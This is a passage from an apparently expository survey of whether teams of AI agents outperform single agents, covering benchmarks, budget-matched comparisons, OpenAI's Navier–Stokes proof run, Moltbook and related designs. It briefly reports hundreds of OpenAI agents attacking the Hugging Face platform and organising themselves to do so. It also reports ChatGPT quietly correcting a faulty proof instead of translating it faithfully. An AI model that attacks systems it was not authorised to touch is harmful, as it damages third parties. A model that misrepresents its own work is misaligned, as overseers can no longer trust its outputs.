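The threshold is less precise than it looks. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could well be zero. With the second coefficient fixed, moving the first from one end of that interval to the other would shift the threshold by almost one standard deviation. The second coefficient is also uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for similarity among results from the same benchmark. There is still a significant tendency for systems to succeed more often on tasks where a single agent succeeds more often. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the threshold, but it may show only that some tasks are easier than others.

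Kim and colleagues also tested the 45% threshold on the two benchmarks they added later. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. This was a real prediction, because the threshold was already in the first preprint. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out two weaknesses. Each combination had only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and Kim and colleagues compared the single agent with the best of the four teams. If all five arrangements were equally good, the best team would still come out ahead 80% of the time by luck. A gain is therefore easy to predict correctly. The threshold was wrong at most once when it predicted no gain, which is harder to get right.

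Yang and Shi also warn that comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score can mislead, because the gain is measured from that score. If the single agent is lucky on the test, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down. High scores and small gains then appear together even if the agent's ability has no effect on how much a team helps.

In the first preprint, the regression explained 51.3% of the variation in success among results held back from the fitting. When the study grew to six benchmarks, this fell to 37.3%, or 41.3% with a measure of ability based on the tasks themselves. Kim and colleagues first reported that the formula worked very well on benchmarks not used to fit it, but in the revision they describe predicting success rates on such benchmarks as a challenge. In both versions, the formula picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. The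 published article calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right.

Some threshold is to be expected wherever agents revise their answers after reading each other's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) derives a simple version in *PACE*, a paper on how to compare teams with single agents. Suppose each round of discussion turns a share a of the wrong answers right and a share b of the right answers wrong. Accuracy then rises only if it starts below

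a/(a + b).

With a at 18% and b at 22%, the threshold is 45%. The doctor in the earlier example, who corrected 40% of an AI's errors and spoiled 5% of its right answers, had a threshold of 89%. The threshold depends on how well the members can tell good answers from bad ones, and a program that tests each proposed change can raise it to almost 100%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi can reproduce the 45% threshold only by choosing rates to fit it, rather than measuring them. This account gives no reason to expect the same threshold for every task.

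### Agents that serve customers

In all six benchmarks, the agent works alone once it has its task. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the threshold on customer service, where the agent has to talk to someone, using simulated requests to an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model played the customer, who revealed information gradually and, in the telephone tasks, also had to operate a device.

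The team had three agents built from the same model. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi limited how many tokens the team could write, based on what the single agent normally used. They did not equalise the number of tokens read, because the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, and a limit on reading would mostly have penalised the team for repeated instructions.

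Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team did worse than the single agent under the main simulated customer in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that met basic quality checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team was 28 percentage points behind on average, with a 95% interval of 12 to 44. In the two cases where the single agent was weak enough for the 45% threshold to predict a gain from using a team, the team was behind by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

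The team was also badly built. Its orchestrator made plans without seeing the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the orders to change data. This broke one of the standards Yang and Shi had set in advance. They fixed the problem but did not repeat the full experiment, so part of the 28 points comes from poor communication within this particular team.

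Yang and Shi found no measurable reduction in harmful changes to customers' records, a benefit that might still have justified using a checker. The team more often ran out of budget or did nothing. The result also depended on the simulated customer. In the combination that ended in a tie, another simulator gave the team a 10-point lead. The experiment could not show whether a team's advantage shrinks as models improve, but it gives companies good reason to start with one agent.

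### More agents, more samples or more thinking

Many earlier studies compared a team with one agent that answered once, without trying to equalize their budgets. Any gain by the team could therefore have come from the agents' messages to each other, or just from the extra attempts and reasoning.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows the difference with a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, in which five agents answered separately, read one another's answers and then answered again. These are the average results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

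| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Majority vote over five separate answers | 74.7% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |

Taking a vote among the debaters' five first-round answers raised accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points over a single answer. The discussion that followed lowered it by about 3 points, leaving debate with a net gain of 4.5. Stopping after the first round and counting the votes would have given a better result on less than half the budget.

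A vote over five answers is not even an equal-budget rival, because the debate costs much more. Suppose the question takes 400 tokens and each answer takes 100. The first round uses 5 × 500 = 2,500 tokens. In the second, each agent also reads four answers, so the round uses 5 × 900 = 4,500. With those 7,000 tokens, a single agent could have answered 14 times. In general, a debate among K agents over T rounds costs as much as

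KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of tokens in a single attempt that the answer itself takes up (0.2 in this example), provided each agent reads only the previous round.

A method with a smaller budget can therefore disprove a claim that messages helped, as the vote does here. To show that messages did help, a team has to beat a method with at least as large a budget. The result can also depend on which resource the researcher holds equal. Agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one agent even when they use more tokens, and the time saved could be worth the extra tokens.

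Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine published studies with 516 team configurations. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single agents given several samples or a matched budget, and did not beat them in 74% of comparisons. In the five studies that reported both a single answer and a sampled baseline, teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were small enough to be luck.

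The nine studies are not a fair sample of the field. Six were designed to challenge claims about teams, one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search procedure. He calculates that adding two moderately positive studies would make the overall disadvantage statistically uncertain. The only study that compared methods across a range of costs found teams 2 points ahead. In the comparisons with a budget limit, which are the most relevant here, teams were only 1.2 points behind, and those comparisons come from two studies.

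He also ran an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens. That difference could be luck, but the debaters' answers had clearly become more alike. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Agreement after a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among agents that answered separately.

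### When a message can add information

If all the agents have read the same material, none can give another new evidence about the answer. One agent may send another a better argument, but a perfect reasoner would already have found it in the material.

The formal version uses mutual information. I(A; B | S) is the number of bits that B reveals about A to someone who already knows S. Let Y be the right answer, S the material that all K agents share, X₁ to X_K the material that each agent holds privately, and M all the messages. The result is that

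if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; M | S) = 0.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, the principle that processing cannot create information about Y. The agents write M from S, their private material, and random choices unrelated to Y, so I(Y; M | S) is at most I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S), which is zero.

Real models reason imperfectly, and messages can save them work. The number 8,051 is all anyone needs to find its factors, but the hint "try 83" is still useful, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The result therefore does not prove that a vote must beat a debate on the same budget. It does imply that agents with the same evidence can gain only from extra or better reasoning, which a single agent might also get by thinking longer.

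Communication can help a team when its agents hold separate evidence. Suppose three agents each hold a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows only one or two of the bits can only guess the answer. If the first two are 1 and 0, for example, the answer is 1 if the third is 0, and 0 if the third is 1. Without communication, a majority vote is therefore right only half the time, however many guesses are counted. If two agents send their bits to the third, it can work out the answer every time.

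A single agent with all three bits would also be right every time and would need no messages. Separate evidence makes a team necessary only when something, such as privacy, distance or the amount of material, prevents one agent from having all of it.

Agents with tools can also gather different evidence. The members of the finance team started with the same question, but one read filings while another read news, so each learned things the others did not know. This helps explain why the team gained so much while debates over a shared exam question produced poor results. In Minecraft, every agent could see the same inventory, so the agents had little to tell each other.

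An agent's private information helps the team only if the agent shares it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden-profile task, a design that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Five copies of Llama had to choose among four candidates. Each saw four shared facts that favoured the wrong candidate and two of six private facts that favoured the right one. A single copy that saw all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Copies that debated with partial evidence were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random choice. A vote over 30 answers with about the same token budget got 1.0%, because nearly every vote went to the candidate the shared facts favoured.

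Debate did much better than voting even though the agents pooled their evidence poorly. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of cases. A version with irrelevant messages from other questions got 24.8%, slightly more than debate, though the difference could be luck. When the other four agents shared an agent's wrong answer, it gave up that answer only 4.4% of the time in a real debate, against 63% when the messages were irrelevant. This experiment used one small model on an artificial task, but results were similar on HiddenBench, a larger test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that groups built from 15 models were right 30.1% of the time when their members held separate information, while single agents with all the information were right 80.7% of the time.

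### One agent with a long memory

In a 2026 study, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born. According to Yang and Shi's summary, the single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that teams led by 7.7 percentage points at 100 tokens, which was too few for either side to finish reasoning, and that the single agent led by 1.2 to 3.5 points at 500 tokens or more.

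Tran and Kiela explain this with the data-processing inequality. A message can contain no more than its writer had worked out, and usually contains less, so an agent that keeps all its own reasoning has at least as much to go on as one that reads another agent's summary. They add the condition that the single agent can still use everything in its context. If the context becomes so long or disordered that the agent loses track of parts of it, a team may do better on the same budget.

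Suppose, for example, that a single agent reads 300 pages of contracts and overlooks half of the important clauses. Three agents read 100 pages each and overlook only a tenth, but their summaries leave out a fifth of what they found. The team reports 72% of the clauses (0.9 × 0.8), compared with 50% for the single agent. But if a better model overlooked only a fifth of the clauses when reading all 300 pages, a single agent would find 80% and beat the team. This advantage of teams therefore depends on models overlooking more when they read longer texts, which developers are trying to fix.

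### Teams of near-copies

A team can also gain if its members make different mistakes, but these teams were too uniform to benefit much. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, the correctness of any two of Llama's 16 answers had a correlation of 0.49. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging those 16 answers is only about as reliable as averaging two independent ones. Part of the correlation arises because some questions are hard for any model, so adding a different model to the team would not remove all of it.

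The few tests of teams that mix different models have found little benefit. Adding answers from a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, lowered the correlation by 0.175, but a mixed vote was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a vote with one model. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised teams did 12.6 points worse on average than teams of only the stronger model, while decentralised teams did 2 points better, mostly because of the stronger member. The benefit of a different point of view was usually too small to make up for the weaker model's lower ability.

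These results are good evidence that several copies of a model are not collectively much more capable than one copy with the same budget. They are weaker evidence about the wider network, whose members can differ much more from one another. In Zöller and colleagues' study, for example, physicians often knew the diagnosis when language models missed it. Hospitals and companies also hold records that they will not give to someone else's agent, so a single agent may lack information that the network has. The hidden-profile results suggest that connecting those who hold such information does not ensure they will share it, but Llama's poor performance is only weak evidence about doctors or about agents trained to share what they know.

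The tests also stop at nine agents. If the formula for turns held for 1,000 agents, a single task would take about 400,000 turns. This extrapolates far beyond what Kim and colleagues measured, but it suggests that groups of that size need to limit which agents read each other's messages.

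## Ten thousand coordinated agents and an open social network of agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had together produced a proof solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That group was more than a thousand times larger than any in the equal-budget tests. Earlier in the year, far more agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network where they posted messages to one another with no common task. Researchers who tested Moltbook found almost no joint problem-solving. Size does not explain the difference between the two groups, and it is unclear how much of it cooperation explains.

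### How the agents divided the work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wondered whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some flow breaks down even though both its starting state and the force on it are smooth.

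OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the work began on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that others had solved two of the Clay problems. OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Clay problems and a few others. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

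Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. OpenAI's staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and later switched them to a further trained version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language with software that checks every logical step.

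So people chose the problems, moved the workers around and decided when groups should share ideas. This arrangement was closer to the hybrid teams in the small-team tests, where members talk to one another under an orchestrator, than to a network that organises itself.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Unless the messages were very long, most of the writing was private work. The agents also can't all have read every message. If messages averaged 200 tokens, each agent would have had to read 540 million tokens, about 40 times as many as it wrote.

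Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an outside estimate that a customer paying retail prices would have spent about $22 million.

The agents also had decades of human mathematics to draw on. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a force that is not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Clay problem, called both men the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

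### What the proof claims and who has checked it

OpenAI claims to have proved versions C and D, though it does not intend to claim the prize. In suitable units, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f,  ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and f the outside force. The second equation says that the fluid cannot be compressed. In OpenAI's solution the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinks and grows longer relative to its width. If the breakdown comes at time 1, the highest speed shortly before it is at least

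c(1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2),

where c is a positive constant and δ is a number between 0 and 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks a hundredfold, this minimum speed grows slightly more than tenfold.

The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks quickly enough. When the vortex core has width w, its length is proportional to w^(1−δ) and its speed to w^(−1−δ). Its energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed:

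w² × w^(1−δ) × w^(−2−2δ) = w^(1−3δ).

Since δ is tiny, this goes to zero as the core shrinks, even though the speed goes to infinity.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. The vortex alone does not quite satisfy the equations, and the mismatch grows without limit as the vortex collapses. The proof adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels most of the mismatch. It then repeatedly corrects the remainder until only a smooth force is left.

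Lean accepted the formal version, but that does not show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the wrong ones in the written proof.

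They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one place, the paper claims to bound a function's derivatives up to some order using four more derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code supports the theorem, but do not say whether the written proof is correct. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

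Two mathematicians at Fudan University, Lei and Ren, have come closest to independently checking the written argument. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) rebuilds the collapsing vortex, and *Part II* (2026) adds the pulses and corrections. They simplify some steps and replace others, but claim no original contribution and call OpenAI's work a major advance. The theorem is very probably true, since Lean and this detailed human reconstruction both support it, but Lei and Ren's papers are also preprints, and no journal is known to have published a refereed version of the proof.

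A separate claim could easily be confused with this one. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Outsiders had not yet confirmed it when Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

### Training models to work together

The small-team tests used models that mostly had not learned to cooperate. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built AI players for poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, thinks this held teams back. According to the newsletter Understanding AI's summary of his interviews, developers had trained earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The models also seemed to tend to work by themselves.

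OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to work together towards goals. Brown had long thought that the field favoured methods that needed too much hand-holding and would not scale well. Understanding AI cites as an example the strict structure and formal hierarchy in a slide from OpenAI's 2025 developer conference, though Brown himself gave no example. The newer agents form their own structures to suit the task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face formed teams and divided the work unprompted.

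Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. He credited the improvement mainly to more general and powerful models and did not say what else had changed, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI found a better way to teach cooperation or whether a better model follows long conversations more easily. Either way, the losses that Kim and colleagues measured in 2025 may not apply to models trained like this.

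He credited the proof mostly to the model, saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are so expensive.

Results that OpenAI released in October support him. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that an internal model received about 4,000 mathematical problems and produced 722 manuscripts. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Most of these problems were presumably easier than Navier–Stokes, so this is not a controlled comparison. But a model that can do this alone would probably also supply most of a group's ability.

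### Speed or ability

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents mostly speeds up work and does much less to make harder problems solvable. In an essay on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he ranks the ways output can grow as agents are added. With linear growth, twice the agents produce twice the output. With a power law, output grows as the number of agents raised to some power. Doubling the output takes four times as many agents if the power is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. With logarithmic growth, each doubling of the agents adds the same fixed amount. In a still worse case, each doubling adds less than the one before, until the gains almost stop.

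An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In every row except the linear case, the first doubling gives a 10% gain.

| How output grows | 1 agent | 2 agents | 100 agents | 1 billion agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 100 | 1 billion |
| Power law, 10% more with each doubling | 1 | 1.10 | 1.88 | 17.3 |
| Logarithmic, 0.10 more with each doubling | 1 | 1.10 | 1.66 | 3.99 |
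| Levelling off, half the previous gain each time | 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Naam judges that the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic growth or worse. He compares this with forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In one model, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times. When Naam extends his curves to a billion agents, the gains in intelligence are orders of magnitude smaller than those assumed in such models.

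He also cites OpenAI's own research, in which token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1, near the bottom of his ranking. This evidence is rough, because researchers use tokens for many things besides experiments, and the supply of computers also limits how many experiments they can run.

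The extrapolation to a billion agents is the weakest part of Naam's case, and he wishes he had more data. In the table, the power law and the logarithmic curve differ by only 13% at 100 agents, which a small test could easily miss, but by more than a factor of four at a billion. Test scores also flatten for a reason unrelated to teamwork, because no group can score above 100%. His evidence is much better for groups of up to about a hundred.

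Understanding AI reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten produced the largest gain. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates how much time a group saves using a formula from economics, in which n workers finish a job n^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, the workers don't slow each other down at all. For groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to estimates for people. Nobody has tested whether this range also holds for 10,000 agents running the Navier–Stokes model.

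| Agents | Speed-up over one agent | Time to find the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 to 631 times | 88 hours (actual) |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 times | 12 to 18 days |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 6 years |

The full group would then have used 16 to 100 times as much computing as the lone agent to get an answer in under four days. It would have gained no ability that the lone agent lacked.

Others describe groups of agents as a new "scaling law", a dependable way to turn more computation into better results. OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 that a model does better if it reasons for longer before answering. Running many agents is another way to use more computation on a question. The context window limits how long a single agent can reason, but a group can hold more material than fits into one agent's window.

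The best evidence for this view is a September paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Understanding AI, teams beat individual agents on some benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. A team finished one task on which the lone agent failed completely. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. A proof in Lean fits that description, so Ord's figures may understate how much the Navier–Stokes agents gained from working together. But the tests covered only a few tasks, and the results conflict with many of those from small teams.

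For some purposes, a faster system is a more capable one. A defence against a computer attack is useless if it takes six years. In AI research, faster experiments can lead to a better model, which then solves problems that its predecessor could not. Brown did not rule out that parallel agents could triple the speed of AI research, but did not expect a hundredfold gain soon.

### Many copies of a general AI

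Genewein and colleagues see large groups of AI systems as one route from general AI to superintelligence. They call a system superintelligent only if it is more capable than large organisations of people, not just more capable than any single person. The benchmark is therefore a network of people, which a group of general AIs might surpass.

The number of available AI copies could grow quickly. By one estimate, better chips, larger investment and more efficient software multiply the effective supply of computation by about ten each year. If that lasted ten years, the supply would grow ten billion times, enough to replace each copy running today with more copies than there are people on Earth. If the cost of a given job fell to a quarter each year, as the same source projects, a job that costs $5 million today would cost about $5 in ten years.

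How far these copies would surpass a single one depends on how ability grows with the number of agents. If Naam is right that gains are logarithmic, a tenfold increase in agents every year adds the same amount of ability every year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. Genewein and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

It is also debatable whether copies of one model form a collective at all. They start with the same knowledge and the same habits, which is why they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem needs an idea the model can never produce. If it doesn't, each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the solution. The chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

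0.5 × [1 − 0.999ⁿ].

This gives 0.05% for one copy, about 5% for a hundred and almost exactly 50% for 10,000. A million copies would still have only a 50% chance. Only adding a different model, a person with a new idea, or new information could raise it further.

The agents started as copies but became different as they worked, and in that respect they were a group. By the end of the Navier–Stokes run, they had written an average of about 13 million tokens each, and no two had followed the same path. An agent that had worked for three days on one part of the argument had information about it that the others lacked, and replacing it with a fresh copy would have lost that work.

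One way to decide is to imagine replacing the group with a single copy that runs 10,000 times faster and can use everything it has written. If that copy could do all the group's work, the group was one system running in parallel, or what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. Brown's remarks suggest that the Navier–Stokes group was mostly like this. But one faster doctor could not replace 10,000 doctors in different hospitals, because that doctor would not have seen the others' patients.

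The Navier–Stokes result is therefore better evidence for what one general model can do with much computation than for the patchwork hypothesis, in which general ability arises from agents that individually lack it. But the model drew on a stored copy of the internet and on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, so the result does not show that it could do without the network.

### Moltbook

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. Posts in which agents discussed their consciousness or founded a religion soon attracted worldwide attention. Meta bought the site in March.

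Within days, Moltbook displayed a count of 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone and reported that about 17,000 people owned those accounts, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register accounts in bulk with a simple script, and the site could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person. The number of owners is better verified than the number of agents, but it does not show how many of the agents were active.

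People also directed much of the activity. Ning Li of Tsinghua University used the timing of posts to estimate how much. OpenClaw wakes its agents on a regular schedule, so an agent left alone posts at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in makes them uneven. Li measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average. For two accounts that both average four hours between posts, one with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18, and one with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11.7 and 4 hours scores 1.18.

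By this measure, only a minority of active accounts looked clearly autonomous. Li traced six viral episodes, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts had written about a third of all comments before the site stepped in. An owner can tell an agent what to write and then let it post on schedule, so the true share of human influence may be higher than the timing suggests.

The agents also had little effect on one another. David Holtz of Columbia University found that in the first few days more than nine in ten comments received no reply, and about a third of messages were exact copies of others. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou tracked the agents' writing over time. The average content of the site soon stabilized, but individual agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked with. No agent remained very influential for long. The researchers attributed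 this to a lack of shared memory.

Heylighen's stigmergy requires agents to build on the traces that others leave. Moltbook kept every post, but most agents never looked back at old ones, and new contributions didn't change them the way edits change a Wikipedia article.

A later experiment, the Superminds Test, looked directly for collective intelligence by placing test agents on the site, which by then had more than two million registered agents. As a group, the agents did not outperform a single leading model on difficult reasoning questions. They rarely combined information spread across several posts and often failed at simple coordination.

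This is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence emerges by itself once enough agents are connected, but weaker evidence about what such a network could do with a purpose. Nobody had given Moltbook's agents a shared goal, a way to divide work or a reason to correct one another, and most of their models had probably never been trained to cooperate.

### Camps in the Flag Game

More agents do not necessarily help, even when they share a task. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata* describes the Flag Game, an experiment by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard University. Each agent sees only part of a national flag and guesses which country it belongs to. The agents then share their guesses with one listener, with many others, or with a manager that gathers them and sends back an opinion. The game ends when at least 85% of the agents agree for three rounds in a row,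 or when they reach a step limit.

Groups did best with about 16 agents. Smaller groups had not seen enough of the flag. In larger ones, agents split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guess.

The flags of Italy and Mexico show how this could happen. Both have green, white and red stripes, but Mexico's has an emblem in the middle. Suppose the flag is Mexico's and each agent has a 10% chance of seeing the emblem.

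| Agents | Chance that at least one sees the emblem | Average number who do not see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 34% | 3.6 |
| 16 | 81% | 14.4 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 57.6 |

A group of 64 agents almost certainly has the evidence it needs. But about 58 have seen only stripes, and if many of them guess Italy, each hears the same guess from dozens of others. The six or so who saw the emblem then have to persuade a majority whose guess seems far better supported. If agents shared what they saw ("there is an eagle in the middle") as well as their guesses, one witness might be enough.

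The best number would presumably change with the size of the pieces, the model, and the rules for communication, so 16 is not a general limit. The Navier–Stokes group was over 600 times larger and still succeeded. One valid proof was enough, and Lean could check it, so the group did not need 85% of its members to agree. OpenAI also kept groups with different approaches apart for a while before sharing their ideas, which would make it harder for one popular mistake to spread to all of them.

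### Holos, a design for millions of agents

Moltbook's agents had no way to find the right partner for a job and got no lasting reward for good work. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that aims to provide both. The system is open to the public and is meant to let millions of agents coexist for long periods. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and an orchestrator divides it into parts and finds agents for them through a kind of market. The system then evaluates the results, and its evaluations affect which agents get work later.

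An agent in Holos combines a language model, a written persona, a set of tools and a memory of past work. Software creates each persona from a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a senior analyst who focuses on privacy and makes charts for financial reports. Until someone needs it, the agent is only an entry in a database, so a huge population takes few resources to maintain. When a job arrives, Holos assigns the agent a model, which may be a small one or a leading one, and chooses its tools from more than 8,000 tool servers. It varies the tools so that agents with similar roles don't all get the same ones.

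This is an efficient way to store agents, but it makes their number a poor measure of diversity. A hundred roles, a hundred qualifiers and a hundred tasks can be combined into a million personas. If a handful of models run all of them, the population has only a handful of sources of general ability. Agents that have done real work and remember it are more likely to differ in useful ways, which is a good reason for Holos to keep them for a long time.

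Nie and colleagues go further and argue that general AI is more likely to come from such a network than from one ever-larger model. They conclude from the "no free lunch" theorem that no single model can be good at everything. Under that theorem, all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible tasks.

The theorem does not support that conclusion. Suppose the task is to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every possible string is equally likely. Any method will be right half the time on average, including a vote by a million agents who have discussed the string. In the real world, strings are not all equally likely, and many tasks share the same grammar, arithmetic and physics. One model can therefore be better than another at nearly all of them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a network to do better still.

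## Language models as a product of the networked public

A single language model can learn the grammar, arithmetic and physics that many tasks share because millions of people have written about these subjects, often on the public internet. On one view, this makes the model a condensed form of collective intelligence rather than a rival to it. This view explains well where the model's knowledge came from but is a poorer guide to its limits, because a model can go beyond its sources when something other than a person checks its answers. Chatbots may also be reducing the supply of new public knowledge. The evidence for this is fairly strong for programming questions and much weaker for encyclopaedia articles.

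### A summary of what people wrote

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue against seeing language models as intelligent agents and compare them with two older kinds of invention. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and libraries, let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, reduce what many people know or want to something simple enough to act on. One of their examples is Hayek's account of markets, in which a price is useful because it leaves out nearly everything about the mines and factories behind a product.

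A language model also leaves out most of what went into it. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that text would fill 60 terabytes, more than 400 times the roughly 0.14 terabytes the model takes up. Training therefore keeps common patterns and loses many rare details. Farrell and colleagues expect such models to be most accurate on subjects that appear often in the training data and least accurate on rare or new ones.

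They describe someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application as dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, wrote that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi (2025)).

Their argument about origins holds up well, but their claim that making the models larger would not turn them into agents has aged badly. Unlike a library, the agents sold by 2026 run their own programs and correct mistakes when a test fails. In any case, a system such as a market can be highly capable without being an agent.

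### The argument from history

James Evans, another of the four, has since made a stronger claim. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), he, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas predict that the next great increase in intelligence will come from societies of people and AI systems, not from one enormous mind. They say earlier increases were social too. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not understand the economy they helped to run.

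Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to work with even more AI agents in shifting combinations. An agent with a hard problem would copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results, and the copies could do the same. Such a society would need its own courts, markets, and checks and balances. They think policies against a single superintelligence may be aimed at a technology that will never exist.

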